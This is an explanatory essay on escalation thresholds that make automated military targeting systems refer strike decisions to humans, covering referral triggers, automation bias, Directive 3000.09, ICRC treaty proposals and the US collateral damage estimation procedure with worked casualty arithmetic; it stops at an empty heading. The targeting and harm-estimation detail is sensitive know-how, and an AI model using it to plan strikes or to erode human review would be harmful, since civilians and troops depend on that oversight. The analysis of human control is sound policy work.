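# When automated targeting must refer a decision to a human

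## What an escalation threshold is and where it sits in a strike decision

Armed forces now use software to find and rank possible targets and, in some weapons, to attack them. An escalation threshold is a preset condition that, when met, passes a decision from the automated process to a person or a higher authority. The condition is met when an indicator, a measured or estimated quantity such as a count of people or the distance to friendly troops, crosses a set limit. The system then makes a referral, which means it sends the decision to a reviewer who may approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more information.

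In an invented case, a drone circles above a road. Its software matches a parked truck to a vehicle type the commander has cleared for attack, scores the match at 0.9 and proposes a strike. Ten minutes earlier, the forecast of civilian harm at that spot was zero, but the thermal camera now shows two more warm figures beside the truck. They could be soldiers loading it or villagers walking past.

The system can continue, hold or refer. If it continues, it relies on a forecast made before the scene changed. If it only holds, the truck may drive off, and nobody has looked at the figures. If it refers, a person receives the picture, but the system still needs a default action in case no answer arrives in time. A rule as short as "refer if anyone appears who was not in the forecast" would settle the choice before take-off.

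Anyone who writes such rules has to decide what should trigger review, at what level the review should happen, and how to keep the operator from becoming an accepted loss. The last question arises because waiting often endangers the people nearest the fighting. A crew that holds its position while a headquarters deliberates stays exposed, and a planner who counts only civilian harm and lost targets will overlook the danger to that crew.

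### Six steps, and where a threshold can interrupt them

Militaries divide targeting into steps in several ways. The Joint Chiefs of Staff teach American targeting staff a six-phase cycle in a student guide. It runs from the commander's objectives to assessment, with the commander's decision in the fourth phase and execution in the fifth. Targets that turn up during an operation go through a faster sequence within the execution phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. A simpler sequence is enough to show where thresholds sit: detect, identify, estimate harm, approve, engage, assess.

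At detection, a sensor and its software mark an object as worth attention. A threshold here guards against bad data, such as a video feed that keeps dropping or two sensors that give different counts of the vehicles on the road.

Identification has a stricter test, positive identification, which is the required level of certainty that the target is the intended, lawful one. Allies differ over when to establish it. In a reservation printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2022), Italy ties it to the "fix" step, and only for targets that come up during operations. The software's score of 0.9 is weaker than positive identification. It measures how closely an image resembles the software's training examples, and does not mean that nine in ten such trucks are lawful targets. A threshold for identification can require referral to a human for every match below a set score, or for every match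 that rests on a single sensor.

The next step is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a strike would cause to civilians and civilian objects. The usual threshold here is the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. At the approval step, the test is mainly whether the person at the screen has the authority to approve the strike.

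The scene can change between approval and impact, and US policy already has a rule for that interval. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. This is in effect an escalation threshold, with time and place among its indicators. It is useful only if it triggers while a human answer can still change the outcome.

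Assessment after a strike comes too late to change that strike, but it can still stop the next one. If the forecast was zero civilian deaths and observers count three, a rule can suspend every proposal that drew on the same data until a commander has reviewed it.

The two warm figures appear late in this sequence. They invalidate the harm forecast and any approval based on it, but not the identification of the truck. A sensible referral therefore reopens the estimate and leaves the earlier steps alone.

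### What the software may do by itself

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share it. They also object that it is broad enough to include decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines. The definition is this broad because the Department classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains, with little regard for technical sophistication.

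The directive's wording may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 text in a draft dated November 3.

A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven needed a team of 20 for targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

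This difference changes what "continue" means in the case of the truck. A weapon that can act alone carries out the attack, while a decision-support system leaves the proposal on the operator's screen with an outdated count of zero civilians.

A threshold matters even in a decision-support system, where a person approves every strike, because that person may have little time to decide. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). This average doesn't show how long anyone looked at a given target, since many teams can work in parallel and planners can prepare targets long before a war. But a contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes much the same pressure on a single commander, who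 must answer for recommendations that he or she cannot fully audit "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Under these conditions, a threshold identifies the proposals for which a ninety-second approval is inadequate and requires more time, more evidence or a more senior officer for them.

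The boundary between the two classes is unclear. CSIS wants to treat the whole software-linked kill chain, the steps from detection to attack, as a weapon system. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that some military AI recommends nothing and only assembles sensor data into a common picture, which still influences what a commander decides. If that picture leaves out the two figures, a threshold based on counting people will not trigger a referral.

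### Approving each strike, or supervising and stopping

An operator "in the loop" must approve each strike, while one "on the loop" watches the system and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first role roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

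If the operator doesn't respond, whether from overwork, distraction or a broken radio link, the strike goes ahead when the operator is on the loop but not when the operator is in the loop.

The same weapon can operate under a human's supervision (on the loop) or need a human's approval for each strike. The American arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023, as cited by Just Security, that the operator makes the final decision on each target. An escalation threshold switches a system between the two arrangements automatically. The system runs under supervision while every indicator stays below its limit, and needs express approval once any indicator crosses its limit.

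The same article gives an example of a gap that such a rule could fill. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's definition lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack "a particular formation of enemy tanks" that an operator selected, but not a general class of target such as one model of tank. It does not settle whether the drones may now hunt the vehicles one at a time. A threshold could settle this by requiring the system to refer the decision to a human when the formation the operator selected has broken up.

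Some weapons operate autonomously only when they lose the link to their operator. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes this use among the more constrained forms of autonomous weapon. These weapons may be unable to refer a decision to a human in flight once they become autonomous, in which case the outcome depends on the default action.

### From machine to operator, and from operator to commander

A machine refers a case to its operator when its rules do not let it settle the case. An operator refers a case to a higher commander when they lack the authority to decide it, though they may see the scene clearly. A system's design can handle one kind of referral well and neglect the other.

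Authority to strike comes from the rules of engagement and from a commander called the engagement authority. Rules of engagement are orders that say when, against what and on whose approval force may be used. They operate within the law of war, which no commander can waive. The engagement authority is the commander who may approve a given strike under those orders. Under the Department of Defense's (2018) joint targeting doctrine, the joint force commander approves the main target list or delegates that approval, a military lawyer advises on how to read the rules of engagement, and the operations staff starts a separate review for sensitive targets. Subordinate commanders can normally change the day's plan to suit conditions, within the guidance from above. The Pentagon approved a newer version of the doctrine in April 2026, which opens the way to more use of AI in choosing targets, according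 to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

Suppose the rules of engagement let the drone's operator approve a strike on this type of truck when it is positively identified and the forecast of civilian casualties is zero. The system refers the two figures next to the truck to the operator for identification. If the operator zooms in and sees soldiers, the forecast stays at zero and the operator may approve the strike without calling anyone. If the operator sees villagers, the forecast becomes two, which is beyond the operator's authority. The truck is as well identified as before, but that doesn't give the operator permission to harm the people next to it. The operator can end the matter by refusing the strike or send the case to the commander who holds engagement authority at that level.

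*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a workflow that separates review from authorisation. Models produce "structured outputs, not executable commands", state-controlled software checks each output for confidence and context, and human reviewers inspect it at checkpoints that policy defines. Only authorised officials can then turn a reviewed output into an operational decision. The design has been published only in outline and without a trial, but the separation is sound because a reviewer who can judge the situation may still lack the authority to act on it.

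Upward referral is also an accepted part of ordinary military practice. Most Western armies profess a philosophy called mission command. As Hepworth and colleagues describe it, leaders state their intent, set the risk threshold and trust subordinates to act within it. A rule that operators may approve only strikes with zero expected casualties is one such threshold.

### Misses and false alarms

Every threshold produces two kinds of error. A miss is a case that should have gone to a human but did not, and a false alarm is an unnecessary referral. If the strike was the commander's to decide, the referral was necessary whether or not the commander approved it.

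The table compares two settings of a threshold on the number of unexplained people near the target. The counts are invented and cover one day with 1,000 proposals, of which 100 needed a human decision.

| Setting | Rightly referred | Misses | False alarms | All referrals | Review time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer at three or more people | 80 | 20 | 120 | 200 | 10 hours |
| Refer at one or more people | 95 | 5 | 405 | 500 | 25 hours |

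Under the looser setting, the two warm figures beside the truck would not trigger a referral. The stricter setting catches this case and 14 others that the looser one misses, but it also produces 285 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra catch.

Referring more decisions to a human can be worth the drawbacks when a missed referral means civilians die. But the Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and says this does not mean "never engaging targets".

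The stricter setting can even catch fewer cases than the looser one. Suppose the reviewers have 20 hours in total. They can handle all 200 referrals from the looser setting with time to spare, and they catch 80 cases. The stricter setting needs 25 hours, so they can properly examine only four referrals in five. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt) would lead them to approve the rest, in which case they would catch about 76 of the 95 cases.

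## What law and policy require a person to decide

The invented figures for misses and false alarms were based on the assumption that 100 of 1,000 proposals needed a human decision. The law partly determines which proposals belong in that group. No treaty mentions escalation thresholds, but the law of armed conflict puts duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out attacks, and governments add their own conditions. Software can check the facts behind some of these duties, but others require a comparison that nobody has managed to express as a number.

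Most of the duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but generally accepts its rules on attack as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty (Schmitt and Schauss, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, 2019).

### Three duties in an attack

The principle of distinction limits attacks to military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An army truck meets the first condition by its nature, but a farmer's truck meets it only while fighters are using it or are going to use it. Schmitt and Schauss think the second condition gets too little attention. They give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will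 cross. Destroying it might make no difference to what the enemy can do, and software that only recognises bridges cannot determine whether it would.

People are harder to classify. Anyone outside the armed forces and organised armed groups is a civilian, and loses protection only "for such time" as he or she takes a direct part in the fighting. A man digging beside a road may or may not be planting a bomb. Lawyers also disagree about who belongs to an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would allow attacks only on members with a continuous combat function, while Schmitt and Schauss would allow them on any member except medical and religious staff. A group's cook is therefore a civilian under the ICRC's reading but a lawful target under Schmitt and Schauss's. A government has to choose between these readings before any software sorts people into categories, because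 the programmers have no authority to choose.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Suppose an attack on the truck is forecast to kill two civilians. If the truck is taking blankets to a barracks, two deaths are very probably excessive, but many lawyers would accept the same number if it is carrying rockets that a crew will fire at a town within the hour.

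Article 57 requires practical precautions. Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. States generally read "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking military considerations into account.

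Article 57 still applies after a commander has approved a strike. The attackers must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The words "becomes apparent" matter for automated systems because software can detect something without any person learning of it. If a thermal camera picks up two figures and the software writes them to a log that nobody reads, the operator will not know of a reason to cancel. A referral informs someone who can act on the new fact.

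### Turning a duty into a trigger

Each duty has a part that a system can check and a part that it can't.

| Duty | What a system can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | Match score, agreement between sensors | Whether this person or object is a lawful target now |
| Refrain from excessive harm | Expected civilian casualties against a limit | Whether the harm is excessive for this advantage |
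| Verify the target | Time since a person last confirmed it | Whether further checks are feasible |
| Choose the least harmful means | Whether planners recorded an alternative | Whether the alternative would achieve the aim |
| Cancel or suspend | Changes in people, vehicles or protected sites since approval | Whether the change makes the attack unlawful |

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack works best as a trigger for referral to a human, because the system only has to compare the current scene with the one the commander approved, without determining what any difference means in law. Special protection also works fairly well, since a system can measure the distance from the target to every hospital on a list. But it will not flag a clinic missing from that list, such as one that opened yesterday in a school basement.

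Proportionality is the hardest requirement to turn into a rule that a machine can apply. A limit on expected civilian casualties can determine who must review a strike, and the American procedure for estimating civilian harm uses one this way. But a busy staff may come to treat a forecast below the limit as proof that the strike is proportionate, even though one expected death is excessive if the military advantage is trivial.

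### How certain an attacker must be

Read literally, Article 50 of the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is any doubt, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilians. On this reading, an attacker must treat the two warm figures as villagers as long as any doubt remains about whether they are soldiers. The Pentagon moved towards this position in July 2023, when it revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

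Schmitt and Schauss accept the presumption but reject the literal reading. They argue that armed forces have long attacked some targets despite some doubt, and that a rule against this would contradict state practice going back to the origins of the principle of distinction. Neither the Protocol nor the ICRC's commentary on it specifies how much doubt is too much. Some of the diplomats who drafted Article 50 wanted a sharper rule that soldiers could understand more easily, but the conference rejected amendments that would have kept the presumption in place until, for instance, a person was about to commit a hostile act.

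Writers on the law have tended to fill this gap with a single level of certainty, as if a target became lawful once the attacker was "certain enough". Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, object that real targeting doesn't work this way, and that a single level fails to balance humanitarian concerns against military necessity. They want a situational assessment that treats uncertainty about the target, proportionality and precautions separately. They use formulae to show how the variables depend on one another, but warn against using them to calculate an answer. They decline to name a threshold and leave the reasonable commander to judge when certainty is sufficient.

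An argument from state practice has an obvious weakness because the practice comes from the states doing the attacking. That practice is better evidence of what armed forces have tolerated than of what the treaty's drafters intended. Still, some version of the claim has to be right, since a rule that allowed no doubt would prohibit almost every attack in a war.

If they are right, a preset trigger looks suspect, because it is the kind of fixed line they reject. In one invented case, software gives a match score of 0.9 to a truck parked on an empty road, where a drone can watch it for another hour at little risk. In another, it gives the same score to a rocket launcher raising its tubes towards a camp of 200 soldiers. A reasonable commander might wait in the first case and strike in the second. A rule to attack everything above 0.85 would be a bad rule because it ignores the difference between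 the cases, but a rule to refer everything below 0.95 would send both to a person, who could decide them differently.

A fixed trigger for referral is therefore compatible with a legal standard that varies, but the cases it doesn't refer are a problem. Under the same rule, a strike on a vehicle that scores 0.96 goes ahead without referral, whether the vehicle is in open desert or beside a crowded market. Nobody assesses the situation at the time of the strike, so somebody must have assessed it in advance for that area, period and type of target. If the fighting moves from the desert into the town, the old limit no longer rests on any assessment and should lapse.

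The ICRC reaches much the same conclusion from a stricter starting position. Its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026 with a summary, begins with the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. Commanders must therefore make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active, accounting for foreseeable changes between activation and impact. The ICRC considers this possible only under tight constraints that leave few enough possible outcomes for a person to think through.

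### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, sets American policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 American government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in its primer, calls the word flexible and says that no single level of judgement suits every context. By that account, judgement covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it.

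The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are certain supervised defences, such as those that protect bases and crewed vehicles from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

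These officials examine a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires it, so they never see the truck or the two figures. But they can refuse a design that has no way of referring such a case to a person.

The directive's rule that applies during an attack requires a weapon to stop or ask its operator when it can't keep within its limits of time and area. This resembles the duty to cancel or suspend an attack in Article 57, but Article 57 may require a halt when the directive's rule does not. For example, villagers may walk up to the truck while the drone is inside its permitted area and has minutes left. The drone then has to stop or ask only if the commander has included a limit such as "no people who were not in the forecast" among the other operational and environmental constraints that the directive mentions.

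### A revision that is overdue

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, dated June 5, 2026, ordered a revision within 90 days. It also directs the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. One of its stated aims is to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

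A week later Ruben Gallego, a senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with objections. His letter (Senator Gallego's office, 2026) is mainly about the danger to American forces. Gallego argues that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews would make friendly fire and civilian deaths more likely. He adds that a host country that loses civilians to an American autonomous weapon may withdraw basing or overflight rights, and that an adversary who knows this has a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident.

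Gallego sent the Pentagon six questions and asked for answers by June 26. He asked how the new text will prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems as well as by the weapons themselves. He also asked whether the Pentagon has briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the office in charge of autonomous warfare has staff who work on civilian harm. His letter predates any new text, so it can't show that a particular safeguard will be removed. Its criticism of the 90-day deadline is stronger, because that leaves little time to study how each change would affect the risk to troops.

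The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of amending the directive. The following year's act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Neither provision specifies when a weapon must refer a decision to a person.

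The April 2026 targeting doctrine reportedly allows more use of AI, and the directive may be changing in the same direction. But only one of the new texts is in place, so it is hard to tell how they will work together.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Real-time supervision would satisfy this requirement, and control through operating limits that people set beforehand might too. An escalation threshold is one such limit, so on the British view a person who sets one well already has some control over the strikes that follow.

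### The ICRC's proposals and the talks in Geneva

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. It would ban weapons whose behaviour and effects users can't adequately understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly. The ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover systems that keep learning after activation. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the type of target, on duration, area and scale, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants a human supervisor who can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

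These limits are close to what most armed forces already do. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always under a supervisor who can intervene in real time. The ICRC is concerned that armed forces are relaxing these practices. In June 2026 it published another paper, *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, urging states to open negotiations on a new protocol that November. In August the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president renewed their joint appeal and said the November conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

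The conference belonged to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had spent three years on possible elements of an agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The draft also calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted by ThePrint in March 2026. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report understated the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

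The group's agreement on wording hid disagreement about its effect. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record when the group finished that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could endorse the whole text without changing anything about its weapons.

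The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules (Reuters in The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). Because the consensus rule lets a single state block a decision, some observers now want talks outside the convention.

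Even a strong treaty might leave much of the problem unaddressed. The experts' definition covers weapons that act without human intervention, and the ICRC's legal paper expressly excludes decision-support systems. Neither covers an operator who approves a proposal in ninety seconds. The duties in Articles 51 and 57 still bind that operator, so they matter more for decision-support systems than anything under discussion in Geneva.

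### Strict rules or flexible ones

Supporters of strict rules argue that the facts about a target can change quickly. A person can surrender, fall wounded or turn out to be a farmer in the seconds before impact, and the ICRC doubts that a generalised target profile can account for such changes. Supporters also point out that states first tried to manage anti-personnel mines with restrictions and precautions, and that many later adopted a full ban. States acted on blinding lasers before the weapon had spread, which the ICRC counts among the most effective steps of this kind. It fears that patterns of use will become difficult to reverse if states wait.

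Strict rules are also easier to check. An investigator can tell from a log whether a system referred every person missing from the forecast. It is much harder to tell whether the level of human judgement was "appropriate", especially if the people who exercised that judgement also decide what "appropriate" means.

Defensive systems provide the best argument for flexibility. A device that protects a vehicle from an incoming rocket has to fire before the crew could read a message, so requiring approval for each shot would leave them without protection. The ICRC itself treats supervised defences of this type as an example of how armed forces already limit autonomy. Schmitt and Schauss make the legal argument that a commander who faces the rocket launcher shouldn't have to meet the same standard of certainty as one who watches the parked truck.

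The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, and Russia contends that existing law already governs these weapons, according to JURIST. Existing law does apply, and it obliges people to judge whether each attack is lawful, but it has no rule on when a machine must stop and refer the decision to a person. Most of the governments in Geneva thought that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

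Separating the duty to refer from the answer to the referral considerably reduces the disagreement. The duty can be strict because the facts that trigger it are fairly simple: someone has appeared, the identification is old, or the target has moved. The answer has to stay flexible because the law makes it depend on the military advantage, the alternatives and the danger of waiting. But a strict duty gives reviewers more cases and leaves troops waiting for an answer under fire. When a rocket is seconds from impact, there is no time for a referral, so the commander has to make the judgement when switching the system on and limit where, when and against what it may fire.

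## Estimating civilian harm and sending the decision up the chain

American forces have for years used a fixed procedure to forecast civilian harm from a strike. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the analyst must send the decision to a higher authority, who may still approve the strike. The fullest public description of such a procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon later released.

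### Which versions are public

The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the first instruction under this title in February 2009 to replace a 2007 manual. The 2015 text, CJCSI 3160.01B, adds lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State. It describes the whole procedure but omits the hazard distances for individual weapons, which the armed forces keep on a restricted website.

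Much less is known about the later versions. Defense Daily says the next one, 3160.01C, is classified. The Pentagon told the newspaper that this version dropped the casualty cut-off value, and that the armed forces stopped using such values in 2018 because they found them neither effective nor useful. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a later version, 3160.01E, dated July 31, 2024. The school teaches the same five levels of analysis as in 2015, and its students still use a casualty estimation worksheet.

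The method of counting seems to have survived, but it isn't clear what limit, if any, commanders now compare the count with. The rule that a forecast above the cut-off value goes to the defence secretary or the president is best read as describing practice in 2015. The method matters well beyond the United States, because schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain teach from the same course material.

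### Five questions before a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions that someone must answer before attacking any target. In plainer words, they are:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, avoid the harm and still achieve the aim?
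4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive for the military advantage, and do the rules of engagement require the next level of command to decide?

Analysts must look for a way to avoid civilian harm before they estimate it. For the truck with two warm figures beside it, the operator might answer the third question by waiting until the figures walk away. Nobody would then need to estimate casualties or call a commander.

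Other staff answer the first question. The Joint Chiefs reworded it in 2015 to make clear that identifying the target is not mainly the analyst's job. The analyst only confirms that someone has identified the target, and stops if nobody has.

The fifth question covers both whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision must go to the next level of command. The first part is the legal test of proportionality, while the second depends on a number in the rules of engagement. When the Joint Chiefs return to this question in the appendix on casualties, they quote only the second part. This is probably an abbreviation, because the same appendix restates the ban on excessive harm a few lines later. But engineers who built software from the quoted questions alone could produce a system that works out who must approve a strike without requiring anyone to judge whether the harm is excessive.

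### Low ends the analysis, high continues it

The analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst looks up a hazard distance, called the collateral effects radius, and draws it around the target to form a collateral hazard area. If the area contains no civilians or civilian objects, the result is "low" and the analysis normally ends. If it contains any, the result is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level.

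Suppose a house stands 300 metres from a target, and the hazard distances are 1,000 metres at level 1, 500 at level 2 and 200 at level 3 (all invented). The house is inside the hazard area at levels 1 and 2 but outside it at level 3, so the result is "3 Low". Under this method, the strike may go ahead, but only with the type of warhead the analyst assumed at level 3.

| Level | What the analyst assumes or adds | Limit on risk |
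|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of a serious wound |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons only | Under 10% chance of a serious wound |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Under 10% chance of a serious wound |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, with people indoors | Under 1% structural damage |
| 5 | A count of expected civilian casualties | The casualty cut-off value |

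A "high" at levels 1 to 4 means only that a coarse method can't clear the strike. The final result can be "high" only at level 5.

Some targets need a casualty count however far away the neighbours are. One example is a dual-use target, such as a power station that supplies both an army base and a town. The analyst treats everyone inside it as a civilian unless there is more specific intelligence. A count is also needed if the enemy has forced or tricked civilians into acting as human shields and the planners can't avoid harming them, or if an outdoor gathering place such as a park lies within the level 3 area. Once a target reaches level 5, it stays at that level even if the count is small.

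Each level after the first places tighter restrictions on the attackers, and the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this can raise the risk to the mission and to friendly troops. A crew that could have used any weapon at level 1 may need one particular warhead at level 4, and may have to fly a less convenient approach to deliver it. A planner who sees only the final rating, "low", can't tell how much extra risk the crew is taking to protect civilians. A referral should therefore list the restrictions along with the result.

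### What a low result still allows

The 10 percent limit refers to a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. A wound is serious if it incapacitates someone and needs treatment at a medical facility.

This limit applies to each person, so the risk that someone in a crowd is hurt can be much higher. If ten people stand just outside the hazard area and each has a nearly 10 percent chance of a serious wound, the expected number of serious wounds is nearly one. If the injuries are independent, the chance of at least one serious wound is about 65 percent. The result is still "low", and nobody is required to count the ten people. The real risk is often smaller, because the official distances include an allowance for inaccuracy and the compilers round them up. Even so, "low" describes the risk to one person at the edge, and an interface that displayed it as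 "no civilian harm expected" would mislead the operator.

At level 4 the limit applies to buildings instead of people. The instruction gives the limit both as less than 1 percent structural damage and as less than a 1 percent probability of such damage, which are different quantities. The reasoning is that civilians will mostly be indoors, where walls protect them from fragments and the main danger is that the building collapses. To keep fragments away from people outside, the attackers must generally set the weapon to explode inside the target or below ground.

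The Joint Chiefs admit that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by a blast, although forces in the field had seen it seriously endanger civilians. A result of "4 Low" may therefore understate the danger to people near windows or thin walls.

### Counting casualties by day and by night

At level 5 the analyst calculates a casualty estimate for each affected building or outdoor area:

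casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The affected area is the total floor area multiplied by the fraction of the building within the hazard area, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. The number of people comes from a table of population densities for the country or region, which lists houses, schools, shops and other building types separately. Each type has one density for the day, one for the night and one for what the instruction calls episodic events, such as religious holidays.

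The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to become casualties, and it can only be 1 or 0.25. A neighbouring building gets 0.25 if only the outer half of the hazard distance reaches it, and 1 if the inner half reaches any part of it. People outdoors and people in a dual-use target always get 1. Casualties include the wounded as well as the dead, so the result does not estimate deaths alone.

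In a hypothetical case, a military depot stands near a two-storey school. The school measures 100 feet by 50, so its two floors total 10,000 square feet. Forty percent of that area, or 4,000 square feet, is inside the outer half of the hazard distance. The table gives 10 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.5 by night. The casualty cut-off value is five.

The daytime estimate for the school is 4 × 10 × 0.25 = 10 casualties, which is over the limit. The nighttime estimate is 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, which the analyst rounds up to one, still under the limit. Because at least one period is within the limit, the final result is "5 Low" with the restriction "Night attack only", and the casualty estimate does not require referral to a higher authority.

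Suppose there is also a block of flats on the other side of the depot, with the same affected area but more people in it at night.

| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft by day | People per 1,000 sq ft by night | Factor | Day estimate | Night estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 4,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Flats | 4,000 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | | 12 | 9 |

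Both totals are over five, so the strike would exceed the limit at any time of day, and the result becomes "5 High". The analyst would also add any involuntary human shields at the target and any casualties that specialist agencies expect from a toxic cloud or flood.

The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on inputs that may be wrong. A small shift in the aimpoint can put one corner of the school within the inner half of the hazard distance, which raises the factor from 0.25 to 1 and the school's day estimate from 10 to 40. A reviewer who sees only the total can't tell whether such a small shift would change it substantially.

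The densities are a bigger worry because they describe normal habits in a region, and war changes habits. Suppose the fighting has closed the school and displaced families sleep there. The correct estimate might be zero by day and eight by night. Under "Night attack only", the strike would then take place when the families are inside. The instruction lets analysts replace the table with current intelligence, but they can only correct for the families if someone has found out about them.

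### When the decision goes up

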